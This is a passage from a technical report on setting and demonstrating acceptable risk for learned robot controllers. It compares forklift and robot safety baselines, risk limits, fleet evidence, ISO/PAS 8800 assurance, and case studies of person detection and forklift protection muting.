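This count doesn't include operating hours. If the country's forklifts ran for 500 million hours a year, 70 deaths would mean a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and if they ran for two billion, the rate would be a quarter of that. A large operator could get a better estimate from the hour meters on its own trucks, though one company might have too few serious accidents for a precise rate.

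The forklift is also an easy baseline for a light robot to beat. It weighs several tonnes, and some forklift casualties are drivers whose trucks tip over. An AMR has no driver and usually carries less, so it ought to be much safer. The comparison is reasonable for an automated truck of the same weight on the same route, provided it excludes injuries to drivers.

Where hours are missing, Jang's study of car crashes offers a partial substitute, which is to estimate a vehicle's exposure from the number of times it is struck. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck other vehicles 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers is 1. A warehouse could similarly compare how often its robots strike other vehicles with how often they are struck, and do the same for its forklifts. But a robot that brakes abruptly may cause more collisions from behind,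 which would make its ratio misleadingly low. The ratio also can't show whether the total number of accidents has risen.

### Conventional robots

Another approach is to require a new robot to be at least as safe as existing ones. ISO 21448 lists this kind of reasoning under the French abbreviation GAMAB, "globally at least as good". Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related workplace deaths between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year.

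That number is low, but most of the robots involved were fixed in place, and conventional robots have usually worked behind fences. The record therefore reflects how well employers kept people away, and provides little evidence of what happens when a robot works beside them. It also lacks data on robot-hours and hours of human exposure.

The safety records of existing robots also lack new kinds of harm. A welding robot does not spill coffee on a colleague or fall downstairs, so its record cannot be used to set an acceptable level for either. The comparison works best when a maker replaces an existing arm's program with a learned policy and leaves the fence, tools and task unchanged.

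### Limits that need no comparison

Some industries set risk limits without using human performance as a baseline. Putze and colleagues note that in civil aviation, catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion hours. ISO 21448 mentions two principles that could provide such limits for robots.

**Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM)** starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is older children. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year and allows a new technical system to add at most 10⁻⁵. For someone who works near robots for 2,000 hours a year, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. This limit applies to each person, so it covers the combined risk from all the robots near a worker.

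MEM protects bystanders well because it doesn't let one person's benefit justify another's risk. But it covers only deaths. A robot that broke a finger every week could satisfy it, so a maker would need further limits for injuries. Demonstrating compliance by direct testing is infeasible, because the zero-event formula requires 600 million hours of exposure without a death.

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** requires the maker to keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive traditionally sets boundaries around this judgement. A yearly risk of death is intolerable above one in 1,000 for workers or one in 10,000 for the public, and broadly acceptable below about one in a million. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, the workers' boundaries correspond to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour.

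The two values differ by a factor of 1,000, so ALARP does not give an engineer a single target. Its strength is that the maker must consider what else it could have done. If a lower speed limit in picking aisles would prevent injuries at little cost, the maker has to adopt it even if the robot already outperforms a forklift. Its weakness is that the maker usually estimates the costs and benefits, and the people at risk may have no part in the decision.

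### The performance-level bands

Machinery engineers already use performance levels, each of which corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. They may be tempted to give a learned policy the same target as the robot's stop function, such as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour for PL d.

The bands don't require injury records, and the risk to people already determines which level applies. But they limit only how often a safety function breaks down, not how often a working detector misses a person. They can therefore serve as a benchmark for a classifier that takes over a safety function, but not as a general measure of acceptable harm from robots.

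### From encounters to hours

Developers usually measure a detector per encounter, while performance levels and injury rates are per hour. Betschinske and colleagues describe the conversion that ISO 21448 uses:

*rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering situations × chance of failure in each*

Suppose the warehouse robot encounters a person within braking distance five times an hour and detects the person 98% of the time, the coverage figure in Negri's requirements. It misses 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 people per hour, or one every ten hours. This rate is 100,000 times the upper limit of the PL d band.

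The following table shows what better detectors would achieve at the same encounter rate. The last column shows how many test encounters without a miss would demonstrate each detection rate with 95% confidence.

| Detection rate | Average time between misses | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10 hours | 150 |
| 99.9% | 200 hours | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 99.99998% | 1 million hours | 15 million |

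Only the last detector reaches PL d, and at five encounters an hour its test would take three million hours.

A miss is not quite the same as a dangerous failure, because a detector that overlooks one person may recognise the next, while a broken stop circuit stays broken until somebody repairs it. Most misses also injure nobody. With the three probabilities used earlier, 0.1 misses per hour lead to 10⁻⁴ serious injuries per hour. At that rate, 100 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year would still cause 60 serious injuries a year, so the detector cannot be the only protection.

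A laser scanner would detect most of the people the classifier misses. If it failed to protect one in 10,000 of them, the combined failure rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is far lower than the classifier's alone but still ten times the upper limit for PL d. To reach that limit, the scanner would have to protect all but one in 100,000.

These calculations depend on how the two layers fail together. Betschinske and colleagues warn that engineers must check for shared causes of failure before relying on redundancy. Suppose that in one of every 100 misses, a stack of boxes hides the person from both the camera and the scanner. The combined rate then cannot fall below 10⁻³ per hour, however reliable the scanner is. A lower speed at blind corners would help more than a better camera or scanner.

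The maker has to establish both the five encounters per hour and the 98%. The conversion lets the team estimate them separately, the first from ordinary logs and the second from staged tests. The chances of error add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence give at least 95% for the result. But the robot's own log contains only the people it detected, so the team needs an independent record, such as ceiling video, to count the others. The encounter rate also changes when the site manager sends the robot through a busier aisle.

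Czarnecki and Kuwajima show that an acceptance criterion can be a limit on the chance of hazardous behaviour in a given kind of situation. This is practical for robots because a maker can test a robot against a per-encounter limit before knowing how often encounters will occur at each customer's site. The maker would then have to state the highest encounter rate for which the limit is strict enough.

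### Koopman's objection to averages

All the criteria so far treat safety as a low enough rate of harm. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, and the legal scholar William Widen argue that this is not enough. They propose a broader concept of safety that also requires a system to satisfy legal and ethical constraints, however low its average rate of harm.

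The evidence comes from real incidents. One robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person, and then dragged them while pulling over. A crash rate counts this as one injury. San Francisco's fire department also reported 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. None of the 74 definitively led to an injury, and a crash rate leaves most of them out.

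The underlying argument can be set out for a warehouse:

1. An average adds up harm without regard to who suffers it or why.
2. A site could reduce its total injuries and still expose one group to a new danger, or leave an obvious defect uncorrected.
3. It is unreasonable to impose such a danger on people, or to leave such a defect in place, when a remedy is available at moderate cost.
4. So a low average does not suffice for safety.

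Suppose robots replace forklifts and yearly injuries fall from ten to four, but all four victims are night cleaners, who had no injuries before. The change would meet a positive risk balance criterion because total injuries fell. The cleaners could reasonably object that fewer injuries to other workers don't make up for their own, especially if a software change would have protected them.

Someone who favours statistical comparison would probably dispute the third premise. Any new technology redistributes some risk, and a rule against every new danger could block a system that prevents many injuries. Waymo's figures imply 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Delaying the service until it never obstructed a fire engine might have caused more harm than it prevented. Rates also capture harm from causes that nobody foresaw, which a list of constraints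 would miss.

This reply is strong against a long list of absolute prohibitions but weaker against the warehouse example, where the employer could keep most of the benefit and still protect the cleaners. Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make all of the same mistakes, so they are not claiming that robots must be perfect. ISO's terminology also partly supports them, because it defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which an average alone cannot represent.

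The two positions are closer in practice than this suggests. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a deployment "safe", partly because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo decides what level of safety is reasonable before release, through a safety case, and uses the crash statistics afterwards as a check. It says its comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish that level.

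The case for constraints is stronger for robots than for cars. A statistical comparison needs a baseline, and most robot tasks lack a good one. The people at risk are also often few and identifiable, such as the cleaners on one shift or the child in one kitchen, so an average over all sites can easily hide the risk to them.

Constraints still need numbers. The maker of the warehouse robot could adopt the MEM limit for deaths, a separate hourly limit for serious injuries, and a rule that no group of workers may face more risk than before the robots arrived. It could also require the whole fleet to be taken out of service after a second injury from the same cause, until engineers remove that cause. This last rule needs no baseline, but the rule about groups requires the site to record, before the first robot arrives, who was injured and how many hours each group was exposed.

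## How much evidence small fleets and integrators can gather

Once a robot maker has chosen its limits, somebody has to collect enough operating hours to show that the robots meet them. By the zero-event formula, showing that robots meet a limit of one serious injury per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a serious injury. Ten robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would need 75 years to log that many hours.

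### Large fleets and small ones

Waymo's robotaxis log 3 million hours in less than four months. They had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At an average of 20 miles per hour, those roughly 50 million additional miles took 2.5 million hours. Stumpf (2026) cites a report that the company wants to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. If it used each car as much as it does now, the larger fleet would log 3 million hours in about three weeks.

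Amazon has more than a million robots (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). If each ran 4,000 hours a year, together they would log 3 million operating hours in about seven hours. But those hours don't all count towards the same claim, because the total combines machines with very different jobs (BTW Media, *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*). Hercules carries shelves along a structured grid, Proteus moves carts through space it shares with people, and the Vulcan arm reaches into crowded fabric shelves. Most of the million move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that pick up products or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

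The following table compares fleets of different sizes. The single cell and the fleets of ten, 100 and 3,000 are invented. NVIDIA (2026) names Amazon, GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian plants among the customers for Agility's humanoids but gives no fleet sizes.

| Fleet | Robot-hours a year | Time to log 3 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| One robot cell, 4,000 hours a year | 4,000 | 750 years |
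| Ten AMRs, 4,000 hours each | 40,000 | 75 years |
| 100 humanoids, 2,000 hours each | 200,000 | 15 years |
| 120 AMRs, around the clock | 1.05 million | Just under 3 years |
| Waymo's cars, spring 2026 | 10 million | Under 4 months |
| 3,000 arms, 4,000 hours each | 12 million | 3 months |

Negri's planned field validation at Amazon would use 120 AMRs. Over six months they would log at most about 526,000 hours. If no event occurred in that time, the upper limit on the event rate would be roughly 6 per million hours. If Amazon extended the test to 12 months, the longest period in the plan, the limit would fall to about 3 per million. Amazon would need around 685 robots to reach one per million within six months.

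Smaller trials provide much better evidence about frequent events than about rare ones. The pilot with ten AMRs would log up to 7,200 hours in 30 days. At five encounters with people an hour, that makes 36,000 encounters. If an independent camera confirmed that the robots missed nobody, this would be enough to demonstrate a detection rate of 99.99%. A small firm could never observe enough injuries to measure their rate directly, so it should measure detections, near misses and late stops, and estimate injuries from them.

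New designs start with very little evidence, even at large companies. Huxiu reports that Vulcan attempted 5,157 picks in the first quarter of 2025 and completed 4,690, or 90.9%. Even if none of these attempts hurt anybody, they would only show that fewer than about one attempt in 1,700 causes an injury. A company may also drop a design before gathering much evidence about it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Blue Jay, an Amazon system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025. According to an update four months later, Amazon no longer used it. A single Blue Jay could have run for at most about 3,000 hours between those dates.

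Firms without a fleet can't easily borrow data from public sources. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), an open dataset, covers nine shifts of 148 to 156 jobs each. If each shift lasted eight hours, the dataset covers 72 hours and could rule out only events that happen more than about once a day.

### Updates and new sites

All these calculations assume a constant event rate, but a policy update can change the rate. If the maker of the ten AMRs releases a new policy every month, the fleet runs each version for a total of about 3,300 hours. Even if no event occurs in that time, those hours support an upper limit of only one event per 1,100 hours.

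Engineers don't always have to discard the earlier hours. If they can show that an update makes a hazardous behaviour at most *k* times as frequent, then *H* event-free hours with the old version still limit the new rate:

*R(new) ≤ 3k / H*

With *k* = 2, the 526,000 hours of Amazon's planned test would support a claim of at most about 11 events per million hours for the updated version. *k* is close to 1 for a change to the robot's status lights, but any value is hard to justify for a retrained policy. Engineers can replay recorded scenes to the new version, but the people in a recording don't react to the robot's new movements. The new version may also steer the robot into situations that the old one never reached, so no recording of them exists.

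Evidence also weakens when a robot moves to another site. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, its cars drove 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta record alone is therefore too short to show an improvement in serious injuries, although the combined record for all five areas is long enough.

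An average can also hide a site where performance is worse. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of four cities in an independent study by Teoh and colleagues where the robotaxis had more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two results are compatible because they cover different kinds of crashes and different years.

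Waymo supplements miles from other cars and cities with new trials. In July 2026, it was testing its driving system in a new car model with a specialist on board, and it planned to offer its driverless service to employees first in four new cities. A warehouse robot needs a similar trial period at each new site because the lamps, vests and shelving may be different.

### Who holds the evidence

Waymo designs its own driving system, runs the cars and records the crashes. For most robots, several firms divide these tasks, so each sees only part of the evidence.

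| Firm | What it can document | What it often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training data, test results, changes between versions | Which arm, tool and room the model will control |
| Robot maker | Stopping distances, force limits, hardware failure rates | The task and the layout of the site |
| Integrator | The tool, the layout, the risk assessment, acceptance tests | What the model learned from its training data |
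| User | Operating hours, near misses, what staff actually do | Failures at other customers' sites |

The integrator has to combine this evidence into a risk assessment, often without a large safety department. An integrator with 20 employees might install 20 robot cells a year. After five years, its 100 cells would run for a combined 400,000 hours a year, but if each has its own tool and task, each configuration would gain only 4,000 hours of evidence a year.

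Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), a survey of 203 European experts, suggests that firms already struggle with conventional assessments. Interviewees said safety compliance for robots without fences can take more than 20% of the engineering effort in large companies. Among 50 respondents who answered a question about risk assessment, 72% reported inadequate data and tools, and 60% reported a shortage of expertise. More than half of the survey's participants came from companies with over 1,000 employees, so small integrators may well find these assessments harder.

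### The safety element out of context

Car suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require of the component, develops and tests it against these requirements, and lists the conditions under which the results hold, called assumptions of use. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one doesn't hold, the carmaker or the supplier has to change something or analyse whether the difference matters.

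The same procedure could pass evidence down the chain for an arm that sorts parcels:

1. The model maker states that it tested the policy on dry cardboard boxes of up to 5 kilograms, with a particular two-finger gripper and the camera within a centimetre of its specified position. It supplies the failure rates from those tests.
2. The robot maker supplies the stopping distance for each speed and load.
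3. The integrator checks both sets of assumptions against the cell and adds others, for example that people can enter only through the light curtain.
4. The user keeps the conditions in place and reports when they change.

If every breach of an assumption could be dangerous, the evidence gives this limit on the rate of hazardous behaviour at the site:

*R(site) ≤ R(while the assumptions hold) + R(undetected breaches)*

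If cleaners knock the camera out of position once every 500 hours and nobody notices, the second term is 2,000 per million hours. Even if the model maker has demonstrated a rate of one per million hours, that evidence barely affects the limit. A sensor that detects the shift and stops the arm would help far more than a better policy.

NVIDIA's design for loading trailers includes a monitor of this kind. If the lights dim or steam obscures a camera, the monitor reports that the AI's output is unreliable, and a controller reactivates the forklift's own safety functions. A similar monitor on the parcel arm could detect unusual images, but it would probably miss worn gripper pads.

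The procedure works well for a chip, whose assumptions of use include measurable limits on voltage and temperature. A learned policy has many more assumptions, and its maker may not know which ones matter. In LIBERO-MAX, for example, policies differed widely in their sensitivity to a shifted camera, so a maker would have to test its own policy to learn whether it needs a strict limit on camera position.

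### Changing the tool, the task or the training data

Integrators are hired to adapt robots, so they routinely change what the assumptions cover. If an integrator replaces the two-finger gripper with a suction cup, the model maker's failure rates for grasping no longer apply. If the new tool is heavier, the robot maker's stopping distances also need checking. The integrator can measure stopping distances again in a few days, but finding the conditions in which the policy drops a box from the suction cup would take far longer.

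A new task can break the assumptions even when the equipment stays the same. A customer who starts sending glass bottles through the parcel cell may consider them just another product. The integrator should therefore write the assumptions in terms the customer's staff can check, such as permitted materials and weights, and block instructions that go beyond those limits.

Fine-tuning, in which the integrator trains the policy further on demonstrations from the site, is harder to deal with than a new tool because it changes the policy itself rather than the conditions around it. The model maker's tests were run on a different version, even if the integrator added only 200 demonstrations and every original assumption still holds. The integrator is now one of the policy's developers, usually without access to the original training data. It can repeat the model maker's tests if it has them, but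 they would miss the rare failures that only long operation would reveal.

Some evidence remains valid after all three changes. The computer's hardware diagnostics and the reliability of the stop circuit don't depend on what the policy learned. A speed limiter outside the policy also keeps working, although a heavier tool may require a lower limit. An integrator that expects to fine-tune often should base as much of the safety argument as possible on these parts.

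### Ways to economise

A narrower ODD reduces the number of conditions to test. The integrator could limit the parcel arm to boxes from one supplier and keep the lighting constant, then add other products one at a time. This is probably the best option for a small firm because it needs no data from anybody else. The drawback is that the arm appeals less to customers, who buy learned controllers largely to handle variety.

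Firms can also pool their data. Seventy-five customers with ten AMRs each would log 3 million hours in a year, but they would all have to run the same version and report events in the same way, including embarrassing ones. If no events occurred, the pooled record would support a limit of one per million hours on the average rate, but a busy site that contributed a tenth of the hours could support a limit of only ten per million from its own record. Pooling therefore works best for identical robots on similar floors, and the robot maker is better placed to organise it than an integrator.

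Simulation provides many more test runs than a fleet can. Waymo (2026) reported billions of virtual miles, compared with nearly 200 million real ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains large models to create realistic scenes, then runs large-scale tests with smaller versions that need less compute. An integrator can't match this, but the York study used a language model on a laptop to generate useful scenarios.

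Simulated hours should not be added to real ones in the zero-event formula. If a robot passes 10,000 simulated encounters, its failure rate is probably below three in 10,000 for that mixture of encounters. At five encounters an hour, this would mean at most one failure in about 670 hours if the simulator were accurate and the mixture matched the one at the site. Only data from real sites can establish either condition.

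Component certificates also save work, since an integrator who buys a certified safety controller does not have to analyse every circuit inside it. But the certificates provide no evidence about the learned policy.

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

Some suppliers assess a whole platform in advance and then inspect how customers have built it into their products. NVIDIA does this through an inspection lab, which checks whether robot makers have correctly integrated its computer, operating software and safety applications. NVIDIA's experts compare the robot maker's system with what they have already assessed, and issue an inspection certificate and a report. The robot maker takes these to a certification body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which makes the final decision. The lab has 43 member companies, 23 of them in robotics and another four in both robotics and vehicles.

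Building a robot on a previously assessed platform resembles using a safety element out of context, because the platform comes with earlier evidence and somebody checks whether the new product uses it properly. This could help small robot makers considerably, since few could afford to assess a complex AI chip themselves. But they must still certify their own application logic, where most of a learned policy's insufficiencies would appear.

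The lab inspects integrations of NVIDIA's products, so NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the outcome. The lab calls its inspections independent, and the US body ANAB has accredited it as an inspection organisation. According to the head of ANSI, the US standards institute, this accreditation confirms the lab's competence and impartiality. Six certification bodies also recognise the lab as part of their process. These checks are meaningful, but the final certifier should still examine the assumptions behind the original assessment. NVIDIA provides its guidance on using the platform for safety only under a confidentiality agreement, which makes outside scrutiny harder. A robot maker with a different chip cannot use this route.

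The platform was also new in 2026. In June, NVIDIA said that TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robotics version for certification readiness, building on earlier work for ISO 26262. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* advises customers to check which configuration and scope the current certificates cover, and an integrator should do this before counting on any saving.

### Do robots need less evidence than cars?

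A robot maker could object that robotaxis are the wrong standard. Warehouse robots are slower, can usually stop, and work at controlled sites, so they should need less evidence than cars on public roads.

A 300-kilogram AMR at 2 metres per second has about 600 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 20 miles per hour has about 80,000. Less energy makes a serious injury less likely, so a higher rate of hazardous behaviour may be tolerable. In the earlier example, one collision in 20 caused a serious injury, which led to a test of 30,000 hours, or nine months for ten robots. If a lower speed reduced the share to one in 200, the test would shrink to 3,000 hours, or about a month for the same ten robots. The maker would still have to justify the one-in-200 figure, but could do so with impact measurements instead of years of operation.

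Controlling the site also helps. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes a risk assessment for a mobile robot at a work site, with measures such as a lower speed, an emergency stop button, clear paths and better ground. An inspector can check all of these within a day, and none depends on a large fleet.

For a slow AMR on a level floor with a working laser scanner, the objection is largely right. It weakens as the load increases. According to Huxiu, Hercules can carry about 567 kilograms, and at 2 metres per second that load alone has more than 1,100 joules of kinetic energy. Workers may also spend whole shifts near the same robots, whereas a pedestrian is near any one robotaxi for a few seconds. More frequent encounters can offset part of the advantage of lower speed.

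The objection does not hold for a humanoid in a home. The robot may be slow, but it can fall when it stops, and nobody controls a home the way a site manager controls a warehouse. Its maker therefore needs more evidence than the maker of a simple AMR, and will probably have far fewer robots to collect it with.

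## Assuring the learned component with ISO/PAS 8800

Makers who can't log millions of operating hours must also rely on how they built and tested the learned component. ISO/PAS 8800 is the automotive guide to that work. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable in every case, because AI applications vary so much and change so quickly. The specification therefore helps each project build its own assurance argument, which resembles a safety case but covers only the AI element.

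ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle. A robot maker would do this analysis under ISO 12100 and pass the results to the AI team. The specification suits robots better than ISO 21448 in one respect, because it also covers AI unrelated to awareness of the surroundings, such as AI that optimises an engine controller. Its concepts would therefore also fit a walking policy that balances using only joint angles and body tilt.

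### The lifecycle

The main steps, applied to the warehouse robot's classifier, are:

1. **Requirements.** The team turns a hazard into a measurable demand on the AI, such as a maximum miss rate for people within braking distance, in any posture.
2. **Data.** The team analyses how gaps in the dataset could cause harm, sets requirements for the data, collects them and checks them. If pickers crouch all day, the dataset needs crouching people.
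3. **Model and architecture.** The team chooses a type of model and the measures around it, such as a second recogniser that works differently.
4. **Evaluation.** The team tests the component alone and then within the robot, both in simulation and physically.
5. **Safety analysis.** The team looks for the causes of the errors that the tests revealed, and for their effects on safety.
6. **Assurance argument.** The team combines measurements with qualitative arguments and judges whether the whole is convincing.
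7. **Operation.** The maker collects field data, re-evaluates the argument at intervals and decides on countermeasures, which may include retraining.

Teams usually repeat this loop several times. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a Fraunhofer IKS white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, explains that developers have to start with an incomplete specification and improve it as they discover errors.

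### Safety-related properties

Developers can't collect enough test images to show that the model is safe by counting errors alone, so the argument also relies on safety-related properties. These are general qualities of an AI system, such as robustness to noise, that affect safety in any application. Kurzidem and colleagues give the example of a requirement that adding noise with an L1 norm below 0.001 to a clear image must cause at most 0.01% new errors. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels.

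That example is much too lenient. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the permitted noise could not change any pixel by even one level. A useful requirement would specify the noise that the robot's camera produces in dim light. Even a model that is perfectly robust to noise could label every crouching worker as a carton.

### Requirements that hold only in some conditions

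A component may meet its requirement in good light but miss it in rain. According to Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify such cases and report them to the engineers of the surrounding system, who can then restrict the ODD or add a safeguard. Patel and Jung studied how to find these cases for a lidar detector used in cars.

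The detector combines four separately trained neural networks. A detection is uncertain if the networks give different positions for a car or have low confidence that a car is there, and the system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames (single lidar scans). Patel and Jung chose a threshold in one condition, such as nearby cars, and used it unchanged in another, such as distant cars. A statistical test then indicated whether the detector met or missed the target in the second condition, or that there was too little data to tell.

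Thresholds set by counting every frame as an independent test often failed to carry over to new conditions. With a limit of 10%, some thresholds chosen for nearby cars failed for distant ones, and some chosen in clear weather failed in rain. In one rain test, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections, barely changed (0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain), so a team that checked only this measure would have missed the problem. At a stricter limit of 1%, some thresholds carried over, but they rejected at least 71% of the correct detections.

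Robot makers should not use this rejection method for detecting people. Rejecting a correct detection means missing a real worker, so a person detector should treat doubtful cases as people, even though this causes more unnecessary stops. Patel and Jung also recommend a second target for missed objects.

Frames from the same recording are not really independent. In one of the two datasets, annotated frames are half a second apart and show nearly the same scene. ISO/PAS 8800 lists splitting near-identical consecutive frames between the training and test data as a lack of independence. When Patel and Jung counted each recording, rather than each frame, as one test, only five of 240 comparisons produced a verdict, all at the 10% limit.

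For the minimum number of independent recordings, they use a version of the zero-event formula that counts tests instead of hours:

*n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)*

Here *α* is the limit on wrong detections and *δ* is the accepted chance of a false conclusion. For a limit of 1%, a team needs 299 recordings to choose a threshold (*δ* = 5%) and another 368 to test it (*δ* = 2.5%), with no wrong detections in any of them. A robot maker with six combinations of lighting and clothing would therefore need about 4,000 separate recordings.

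### The Fraunhofer project

Kurzidem and colleagues applied the lifecycle to a robot arm in a production hall, which they recreated in a laboratory. Workers walk freely around the hall, sometimes carrying tool boxes, and automated vehicles deliver goods. The AI must stop the arm when a person comes near but let it continue when a vehicle does, because the team did not consider a collision between the arm and a vehicle a safety hazard.

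The team used a risk assessment under ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 to derive the top-level requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. For the AI, this became a "sufficiently low" miss rate within the ODD. The team defined "sufficiently low" by PL b, whose upper limit is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They structured the ODD according to PAS 1883, an automotive specification, and included the usual limits on how fast people walk and reach.

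Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth from different angles. The team looked for scenes that common detectors handle poorly, and recorded more whenever it found a new problem. The design combines AI detectors with a conventional motion detector as a fallback for when the AI misses someone.

The test set contained 2,520 frames with 7,532 annotated people. The AI missed 1,897 of them, a miss rate of 0.2518, or about one in four. Because the test set included many hard cases, such as hidden or fully covered people, the miss rate on an ordinary day could be much lower. It still fell far short of the requirement, so Kurzidem and colleagues proposed combining consecutive frames. The system would then overlook a person only if it missed them in all *n* frames:

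*0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, so n ≥ 9*

With nine frames, the calculated probability of a miss is about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Why nine frames are not enough

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if misses in successive frames are independent. Kurzidem and colleagues state this condition and explain that it means no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. But their examples include a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person whose body is mostly hidden behind a box. At 30 frames per second, nine frames take 0.3 seconds, so the camera takes nine nearly identical pictures of the person bending down.

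A simple model shows how much this matters. If the AI persistently misses a share *q* of the people who enter, and misses the others independently with probability *p* in each frame, then:

*P(missed in all n frames) = q + (1 − q) · pⁿ*

If one entry in 1,000 involves a person the AI persistently misses, the probability cannot fall below 10⁻³, however many frames the system combines.

The units also differ, because the calculation gives a probability per entry and PL b limits failures per hour. If people enter the area ten times an hour, the ideal figure is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times the upper limit. Eleven independent frames would bring it below the limit. But with the persistent misses included, the rate would be about 10⁻² per hour, or one overlooked person every 100 hours.

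Waiting for more frames also gives a person time to move closer to the robot. At ten frames per second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, during which a walking person covers 1.4 metres. Designers would have to add that distance to the protective separation.

The motion detector is a more promising remedy because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. But it can't detect someone who kneels motionless, and if it stopped the arm for every movement, passing vehicles would stop it too. The extra cameras help detect people hidden from one angle. Kurzidem and colleagues left evaluating these remedies to the next round of the lifecycle. The project therefore supports using the lifecycle for robots, since the evaluation revealed the weaknesses before anybody relied on the detector, but it provides no evidence that the detector meets PL b.

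### When learned perception may mute a forklift's protection

An autonomous forklift's sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops inside a trailer. NVIDIA's "outside-in" design for loading trailers addresses this by using AI-equipped cameras in the building to help decide when to mute the forklift's own protection. The controller mutes the protection only while the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, and restores it when a worker steps into the area.

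Three further parts guard this decision:

- **Safety AI Monitor:** makes the controller restore the protection if images are unfamiliar, a camera is blocked or a connection drops.
- **Safety Event Integrator:** combines reports from several cameras, forwards those with high confidence and discards late ones.
- **Safety Decision Maker:** makes the final decision by fixed rules, on a part of the chip isolated from the AI computing.

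TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. The guards handle dim lights, broken connections and a crashed AI program well. They offer less protection if the cameras miss a worker crouching beside a pallet in good light, because the image may contain nothing unfamiliar. If workers entered twice an hour while the protection was muted, and the cameras missed one entry in 1,000, someone would walk unprotected near the forklift about once every 500 hours.

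Firms that adapt the design can change the rules for combining reports, but they need to require high confidence only for reports that an area is clear, since requiring it for reports that a person has entered would be dangerous. The system can safely discard a late report of a worker only if it also restores the protection when it has no recent report. A light curtain at the edge of the loading area could detect workers without having to recognise them, but the forklift would also interrupt the curtain each time it fetched a pallet.

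### Policies that output actions

Engineers can label every person in a camera image and count how many a detector misses, but a policy that outputs movements has no single correct output to label, since a robot may pick up a cup from the side or from above. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) note in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a policy can generate very different actions from the same observation during a successful run. The distance from a demonstrator's movement is therefore a poor measure of error, and a wide spread of possible actions does not necessarily mean that the policy is uncertain. The requirement has to limit dangerous behaviour, as the speed limit for the parcel arm does.

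The data step is also harder to complete. Many of these policies start from a large model that another company trained, often on data it has not disclosed. The robot maker can analyse its own demonstrations but not the earlier data, so it can't check which situations are missing or whether its test scenes were already in the training set. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* adds that developers cannot tell whether a policy has enough experience around a given situation. A change that looks trivial to them may make the policy unreliable.

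Errors also build up over time, because each action changes the scene that the policy must handle next. Even if each of 200 decisions independently had a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, only about 82% of runs would contain no error. In practice, an early mistake makes later ones more likely, because it leads to positions that the demonstrations rarely include. Engineers therefore have to evaluate whole runs. By the formula used for the lidar recordings, 299 independent runs without a hazardous event support an upper limit of 1% on the chance of such an event per run.

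The lifecycle's steps remain usable for such policies, but testing provides weaker evidence than it does for a detector, so the lifecycle's last step, monitoring in use, becomes more important.

### How runtime failure detection works

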